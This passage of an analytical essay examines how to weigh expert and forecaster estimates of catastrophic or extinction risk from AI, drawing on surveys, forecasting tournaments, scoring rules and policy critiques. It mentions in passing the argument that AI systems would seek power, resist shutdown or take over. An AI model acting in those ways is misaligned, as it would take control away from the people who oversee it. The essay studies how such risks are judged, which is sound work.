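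Following trusted people is risky if they also follow each other. Suppose one researcher becomes more worried after studying an incident, and nine colleagues raise their estimates because they respect her. An outsider sees ten worried experts, but only one has examined the evidence. Bostrom and colleagues make a related point about Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a large group's average judgement tends to be close to the truth if its members are right more often than not. The theorem requires their errors to be uncorrelated, but people who read the same essays and work in the same offices probably make many of the same errors.

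### How people end up on each side

People who are worried about AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so a poll of safety researchers will show a lot of worry whether or not the arguments are good. Suppose 1,000 machine-learning students study the arguments, and 900 put P(doom) at 1% while 100 put it at 30%. Half of the worried students and nine of the others become safety researchers, and the rest go into other kinds of AI work. The average P(doom) will be about 26% among the safety researchers, compared with 3.9% among all the students. It will be about 2.5% among the rest, so a poll of ordinary AI researchers would give a figure that is too low.

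This means that people's worry is weaker evidence if they chose the field because they were worried than if they came to it for other reasons. 3.9% may still be the wrong answer, since the 100 worried students may have understood the arguments better than the rest.

Other researchers' lack of concern can also be weak evidence. *Facing ai extinction*, a 2023 New Scientist article, describes how its author, an AI researcher, knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down but assumed that colleagues had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the author had concluded that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical, including memories of earlier hype that had come to nothing. If many researchers assume their colleagues have checked the argument, a whole field can stay calm without anyone having checked it.

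Field's 2025 survey is the most direct attempt to find out whether unworried experts know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

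Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15% agreed with that statement, compared with 41% of the others. Field also describes two clusters of belief, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. People who saw it as a tool tended to know less about AI safety. But safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine-learning concepts than other respondents did, so each side could argue that the other lacks relevant knowledge.

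The survey has serious limits besides its low response rate. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's own work, and their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey. Familiarity with a term is also an imperfect measure of familiarity with the argument behind it. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most hardly knew the name for that idea.

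The respondents were also less divided than the two clusters suggest. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration could explain the case for worry and still rejected it, so ignorance is probably not the main reason for their skepticism. Ignorance may explain much more of what the typical machine-learning researcher thinks, because that researcher has never had a reason to study the subject so closely.

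### What surveys of AI researchers measure

AI Impacts, a research group that has polled the field since 2016, ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers in 2023. It asked them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 2,778 researchers took part and 1,321 answered this question. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

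AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and about 14% responded. Half of those who answered put the probability at 5% or more. If that holds for all respondents, people who gave such an estimate make up 7% of those invited. Nobody knows what the 86% who didn't respond think, so the true share could in principle be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The error from non-response is likely to be much smaller than that range allows, because most people who ignore a survey are probably just busy.

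Some people declined to take part because of their views, however. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If other skeptics did the same, the published median is too high. According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts pays respondents to raise the response rate. It also asks similar questions in several ways because earlier surveys showed that answers depend on seemingly unimportant differences in wording.

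Who gets asked matters even more. According to Field, roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. In another group, three-quarters put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this group as mostly junior AI professionals. They had volunteered to forecast AI progress, and people who expect a lot of progress may be keener to do so.

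More than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This suggests widespread unease, but it can't be converted into a P(doom), since someone who puts the risk at 1% might also want a slowdown.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models' agreement adds little to what people had already said, because developers train the models on much of the same text, which includes a great many people saying 10%. Agreement among 241 experts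 who had studied the question separately would be stronger evidence.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied how hearing the case for worry changes people's estimates. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after.

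The survey used AI Impacts' question with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. Respondents chose from seven probability ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them and six lowered them. The people who knew least about the subject changed their answers the most.

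| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Bayes' rule would predict this pattern, because an argument provides new information only to someone who hasn't already heard it. The same pattern would appear if the argument were persuasive but wrong. The small decline among experts comes from two people, who may have found Kestin's counterarguments more interesting than Soares's case. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, but this measures how much better the data fit a real upward shift in opinion than random movement in both directions, not whether AI is dangerous.

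The shift from 50.5% to 56.9% was also small in terms of odds, multiplying them by about 1.3. The same update would move a researcher from 5%, the AI Impacts median, to 6.4%, and a skeptic from 0.12% to about 0.16%. The choice of audience made a much bigger difference, since people who came to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put the probability at around 50% before Soares spoke.

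Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and some attendees may have felt they ought to report more worry afterward, even anonymously. The study had no comparison group that heard a skeptic's talk, which might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction. It also didn't follow up with attendees. The result is compatible with Field's, in which much shorter readings had no clear effect on a group of mostly machine-learning researchers.

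### Motives in both camps

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, describes one reason for not being worried in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He had resisted thinking about the subject because he was afraid of what he might have to do about it. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he asked, could he look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance? He had avoided Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

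Gowers began to study the question after Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and invited him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be. He divides the debate into layers: the objections that occur to people first, the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, and he now thinks he offered little beyond the first layer. His main argument in that conversation was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone.

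Gowers is too uncertain to try to persuade readers of any particular view. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and he took this as a reason to read more instead of adopting their probability estimates. That seems sensible for someone who has the time. Reading more doesn't free him from other people's influence, though, since the colleague who gave him Soares and Yudkowsky's book had herself moved into AI safety.

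Critics of those who warn of AI catastrophe often suspect financial motives. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that September's warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the extinction story one that the industry imposes.

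A financial motive for warning about AI makes the warning weaker evidence of danger, but doesn't make it evidence of safety. Suppose insiders would raise the alarm with a probability of 60% if AI were dangerous and 40% if it weren't. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a listener's probability of danger from 10% to 14%. If the prospect of a share sale raises the probability of a false alarm from 40% to 55%, the ratio drops to about 1.1 and the listener's probability rises only to 11%. An alarm would be evidence of safety only if insiders were more likely to raise it when AI was safe.

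The financial explanation also fits some facts badly. As Benthall acknowledges, people worried about extinction long before these companies had anything to sell, and that worry helped motivate several of their founders. In the post that started September's argument, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and wrote that executives tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. If so, their public estimates are lower than what they believe.

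Money can also bias people the other way, since someone who earns a living by building AI has a reason to believe that the work is safe. Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice may lower researchers' estimates. Social pressure probably affects both sides. A safety researcher with a P(doom) of 0.1% might find it awkward to explain why they do their job, as might a machine-learning researcher with a P(doom) of 50%.

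One way to reduce these problems is to ask people with less at stake. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president saying that people should be very worried about the speed of AI development. Green (2026) explains in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see this independently of the companies. The organisers excluded Terence Tao, who supported the letter, because he had collaborated with the AI industry. The signatories have watched AI overtake them at parts of their work, so they are good witnesses to how fast it is improving, but they have no special knowledge of what it will do next.

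Marcus makes a similar distinction in his reply to Coxon. He defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that someone who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic can testify to what people there think. Coxon's resignation is further reason to believe he is sincere. But whether his former colleagues are right about extinction is a separate question, and working with them doesn't make him an expert on it.

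## Checking forecasters against what happened

A forecasting record is one of the few grounds for trusting someone that doesn't require agreeing with them first. Measuring it takes a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The two usual ones are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If f is the probability someone gave to an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then:

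Brier score = (f − x)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(f) if the event happened, −ln(1 − f) if it didn't

Lower scores are better for both. Both are also "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe.

The two forecasters from earlier each called 100 events 90% likely and another 100 events 10% likely. For the careful forecaster, 89 of the first group and 11 of the second happened, compared with 70 and 30 for the overconfident one.

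| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.098 | 0.347 |
| Overconfident | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| Overconfident, had he said 70% and 30% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Someone who says 50% every time | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The overconfident forecaster gets the same Brier score as someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time, but a worse logarithmic score, because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, since half of the 200 events happened. A good forecaster has to be calibrated and also tell likely events from unlikely ones.

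Very small probabilities are much harder to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and one event happens, as the first forecaster expected. Their average Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.00100 and 0.00108. Their average logarithmic scores differ more, at 0.0079 and 0.0146.

No scoring rule can reliably separate a forecaster who says 0.1% from one who says 1% on a short list of questions. If none of 100 events happens, the first forecaster gave that result a 90% chance and the second gave it 37%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2.5. To have less than a 1% chance of picking the wrong forecaster, we would need about 1,200 independent questions, with about one event expected if the first is right and twelve if the second is. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 16,000 questions, even if we accept a 5% chance of error.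 Real questions are rarely independent, so we would need even more, and nobody has a record that long on anything resembling AI catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included some questions with early deadlines, partly to find out whether accurate short-run forecasters tend to hold any particular view of the long run. The organisers published the first scores in September 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises them. By then 38 of the 172 questions had answers, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons.

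Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

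Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

That lends limited support to the skeptics' preference for base rates and precedent. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where a prediction of no change is bound to do well over three years. Predicting no change in AI would have missed all of its progress.

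Both groups underestimated that progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
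| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress would now be more than 98% sure that the specialists had the better view of it.

That multiplication assumes that the four results are independent. They probably aren't, because all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, and a group that underestimated this would get all four questions wrong. If the four results count as only one, the ratio is only about 3 or 4 to 1, and the same person should be 75% to 80% sure. The true ratio must lie between 3 and 65, and it seems closer to 3, since three of the four questions were about test scores for the same kind of system.

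Even weighting the specialists 65 to 1 over the superforecasters would change P(doom) little. The tournament's median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% for the specialists and 0.38% for the superforecasters. Equal weights give an average of 1.7%, weights of 4 to 1 give 2.5%, and weights of 65 to 1 give just under 3%. The unequal weights also favor the specialists too much, because they assume that being right about the speed of AI progress makes a group equally right about its dangers. A superforecaster can admit being badly wrong about the Olympiad and still think that human extinction is very hard to bring about.

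The results for climate technology give another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

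In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI specialists may have understood their field unusually well, or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field and AI happened to progress fast. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

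Individual accuracy scores don't help choose between high and low estimates of existential risk either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This removes an argument either side might have used, but it doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant to long-run questions. With only 38 questions, many of them related, a good deal of each person's score is luck, which would hide a real correlation. A larger batch of questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

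### Forecasts with 25 years to run

Crowds of forecasters do well on ordinary questions. A study of about a million resolved questions and contracts, with deadlines from hours to years away, found that collective forecasts in 12 subject areas generally matched how often events happened. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) also reports systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

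Much less is known about forecasts over longer periods. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that most arguments on the subject consist of anecdotes, and that a proper experiment takes at least ten years. The best exception is a set of forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could finally score in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate experts and well-educated generalists were over 5, 10 and 25 years.

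The sample was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change. For the nuclear questions, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

Experts forecast nuclear weapons questions better than generalists did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. Their forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, from about 0.02 at 5 years to 0.05 at 25, but stayed useful. A forecaster who knew in advance that 12% of the 25-year questions would come true, and answered 12% every time, would have scored about 0.10. The experts also weren't simply alarmists. When they called an event more likely than not, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

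Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparable principles for predicting when a border will move.

Forecasting AI catastrophe involves both kinds of question. Whether a system will pursue goals that nobody gave it is partly a technical question, so specialists should have an advantage. How governments and companies will respond is closer to the border questions. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed more about whether society could contain a dangerous system than about whether engineers could make one safe. The Tetlock results give little reason to trust AI specialists' forecasts of how well society would contain it.

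The study also gave its forecasters favourable conditions. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose quantities that change slowly, which few people expect of AI, and they describe the questions as easy ones in a placid period of history. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, gives the accuracy of the 25-year nuclear forecasts as 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists, on a measure where 1 means ranking every country that went nuclear above every country that didn't and 0.5 is chance. It suggests that such high scores reflect some mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

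The 1997 group answered one question much more like P(doom), about whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The averages were:

| Period | Nuclear experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the experts, who had given lower probabilities, got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored everyone as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. In that scenario, the experts' logarithmic score was 3.21 and the others' was 2.63, so a single event would have reversed the ranking.

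The peaceful outcome also doesn't show what the risk was. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been about a 28% chance of 25 years without a war. Tetlock and colleagues say they can't tell whether the annual risk was 5% or a billion times smaller. They recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

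Estimates with different deadlines should be compared with caution, because forecasters may adjust too little for longer periods. If the risk stays constant, the non-experts' 18% over 25 years implies 55% over a century, but they said 42%. The experts' 11% implies 37%, close to the 40% they gave. The non-experts may have expected the world to become safer. But on the other questions too, forecasters who began with a 5-year probability of 10% or more mostly raised it too little for the longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people stay too close to their first number. Someone who extends a P(doom) for 2030 to 2100 could easily adjust too little for the same reason.

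### How to ask for a very small number

Forecasters in that study could answer only in multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, and were told to round anything below 5% to zero. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. On this scale, the skeptics' 0.12% and a forecast of 4% would both be recorded as zero.

A finer scale lets people express the difference, but they may not have a stable number in mind. That would explain why the public's median estimate for AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when FRI showed people a list of unlikely events. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director says that when his team removed the least likely examples from the list and asked again, several people chose the lowest number available.

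Those people may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", in which case neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is their real estimate. Karger also mentions Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was optimistic about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at perhaps 15%, so some people apparently use 15% to mean that something probably won't happen.

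Examples of known probabilities can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is around 1 in 50,000. One guess isn't enough to show that the method works, but researchers could test it by asking about rare events with known frequencies in different ways and comparing how accurate the answers are. FRI had begun an experiment of this kind by 2024.

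It is still unclear whether a method that works for bee stings also works for AI. Rodriguez could compare stings with lightning because she knew something about how often people encounter each. A list of rare accidents gives forecasters no similar basis for judging superintelligence, and its small numbers may lower their estimates for no good reason. When Karger gave the interview, FRI had not yet tested the lists on superforecasters or specialists, who may be harder to sway because they have already thought about the subject.

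However, wording affects even experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers for forecasts in two ways. Some named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, such as 50%. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. A consistent forecaster would give the same timeline either way, but the two versions produced different answers on every prediction question. The paper averaged them, which is a reasonable compromise but doesn't show which version was closer to what respondents believed.

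### The expert panel

FRI now surveys experts repeatedly so that it can score their forecasts as results arrive. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in 2025 and includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

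That wave asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous hard problems in mathematics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. FRI can learn something from that forecast before then. If the experts thought a solution equally likely in any year, their 60% implies only about a 7% chance by the end of 2026. A solution that early is therefore evidence that they expected too little of AI, though it doesn't contradict their forecast.

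AI has progressed faster at programming than the panel expected. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a programming task AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. AI could handle tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that most of the growth experts had expected by December happened within three weeks.

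Forecasts of AI progress haven't always been too low. In a separate survey at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI checked a year later, the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants also underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

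Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's importance faster than experts have. FRI asked both groups in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them. Both groups now give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

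Experts are still less worried than the concerned group, despite agreement about progress. The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' forecasts without either assumption, and the median forecasts of four leading AI models on a similar question.

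| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

A tenth of humanity could die without any risk of extinction, so these experts' P(doom) should be lower than the table's figures, unless they also count as doom a takeover that leaves most people alive. The table also suggests that surprises about AI progress should have a limited effect on their forecasts. Even if they became certain that progress would be rapid, their median for 2100 would only double, from 5% to 10%. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything killed so many people, which is much the same argument the 2023 skeptics had made.

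The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a catastrophe of this size a 12% chance by 2100. The new panel's figure is lower, at 5%, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel includes economists and policy researchers who may never have been as worried as the specialists recruited in 2022. FRI can measure changes of mind only by asking the same people the same question again, as it did about AI's importance.

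On smaller disasters, superforecasters are now more pessimistic than experts. They put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both think that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. This forecast will be much easier to check than a P(doom), so it may show within a decade whether the panel overestimates or underestimates harm as well as progress.

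The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention because the models have a track record too. In July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on FRI's standard forecasting test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how its performance declines on other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if another event came first.

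Models can also answer thousands of questions, so researchers could test them on enough rare events to check whether their 0.1% forecasts are accurate, at least for events with a known frequency, such as accidents and epidemics. AI catastrophe has no known frequency, and models' estimates of it differ, as people's do. Anthropic's Opus 5 put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put it at 7.5%. If none has happened by then, that will be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, with a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1 to 1.

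## One number, a range or no number

If we are unlikely to know in 2050 whether 1.5% or 7.5% was the better forecast, it is fair to ask why anyone should state a single number. The usual defence is that a decision depends on one even if nobody states it. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay think people should use fewer numbers about a radically unknowable future. A hostile article on their work, UnHerd's *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020), lists among their examples Barack Obama's uncertainty about whether Osama bin Laden was in a house in Abbottabad. Obama could decline to give a percentage, but he still had to decide whether to order the raid, and ordering it made sense only if he thought bin Laden was likely enough to be there.

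How likely is "likely enough" depends on the stakes. Suppose a safety measure costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk of a catastrophe, which would be a loss of L in the same units as the cost. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the measure is worth adopting when

p × r × L > c, or p > c / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects a measure with a break-even probability of 1% is acting as if its P(doom) is below 1%. One rejection gives only that upper limit, but a government that judged many measures consistently would accept those with break-even probabilities below some threshold and reject those above it. That threshold is its P(doom), even if no official has stated it.

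A stated number is also easier to criticise. Scott Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will extinguish humanity run from one in five to one in three. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that these estimates make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, according to betting odds. Pinker couldn't have made this comparison if Alexander had only called the risk serious, though it doesn't refute Alexander's estimates.

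Stating a number can also help people notice mistakes in their own thinking. The skeptic in the 2023 project who forecast one in 100 million saw that this was too low after considering how later events might change the forecast. The error would have been much harder to notice if the forecast had been "almost impossible".

### Numbers as grounds for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and don't mind forecasters doing so as an academic exercise. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to governments basing policy on these estimates, because they think a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who wants to ban companies from releasing models that anyone can download must therefore be able to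 justify the estimate to the people the ban would harm. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to convince a doubter, and think all of them fail for AI extinction.

A forecaster can estimate a probability inductively from past cases, which are an excellent guide for a coin toss. For car accidents, using a different dataset might change the answer by an estimated 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. Political upheavals are harder to forecast this way, and extinction through AI is harder still, because no past case shows whether anyone can build or control a superintelligence.

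A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable model. Astronomers do something like this for asteroids. They extrapolate how often large impacts happen from thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use data from nuclear tests to help work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Attempts to model AI have mostly estimated how much computation it would need by comparing it with the brain. Those comparisons are less reliable than the asteroid physics, and they don't address whether humans would lose control.

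The remaining option is a subjective estimate, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the 2022 tournament, where the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants gave no quantitative models in their written reasons of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. They suggested, for example, that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

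A good forecasting record could make up for a missing explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can have the right sort of record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better, we would need about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score. We would need so many because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one in a hundred of those is about an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about events that rare, roughly a thousand would be enough, which is still far more than anyone has.

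Their argument that estimates are probably too high is less convincing. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with a wide range of plausible values has a reason to report a high one. As they explain in a note, this forecaster scores best by reporting the mean of the range, though the median may be closer to what the forecaster believes. But the mean is the right number for a decision, for the same reason that a coin toss between a 1% risk and a 49% risk is a 25% risk.

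Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that the people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a sound rule for passing laws, but it is not a way to measure the risk, because an estimate corrected only for errors that make it too high will end up too low.

### Uncertainty on both sides

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to use numbers still make forecasts. "Negligible" and "not urgent" are forecasts, and a survey of 23 NATO officers found that people interpret such words very differently. Numbers also let people follow a changing risk. In December 2021, when commentators were publishing confident articles on both sides, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The estimate rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

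The example supports forecasting in general better than it supports a P(doom). The Metaculus question had a deadline about a year away, and forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border. The use of nuclear weapons is a closer comparison to AI catastrophe, with one wartime precedent and several near misses. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, has compared forecasting it to predicting an American presidential election using only the results from before 1804. He still thinks people should try, partly because forecasting makes them ask which events would make escalation more likely.

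Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay found a different weakness. The essay advises governments not to restrict AI development, calling restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. It recommends policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked how anyone could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful if the risk is unknowable, and whether policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

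The objection is mostly right. People can sometimes know that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, just as they know that leaving a door unlocked makes burglary more likely. But people disagree about whether AI restrictions raise or lower the risk, and calling the restrictions unnecessary requires a view about its size. Another reader, commenting when the newsletter was still called AI Snake Oil, replied that restricting AI could also have enormous downsides, which the critics weren't counting. That is a good reason to weigh the downsides of restriction against its benefits, but the benefits depend on the probability of catastrophe.

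Testing a policy only against a negligible risk also means that the lowest estimate alone can rule it out. Someone could just as easily require every policy to be adequate if Yampolskiy is right, and then the highest estimate alone could rule a policy out.

### What listeners hear

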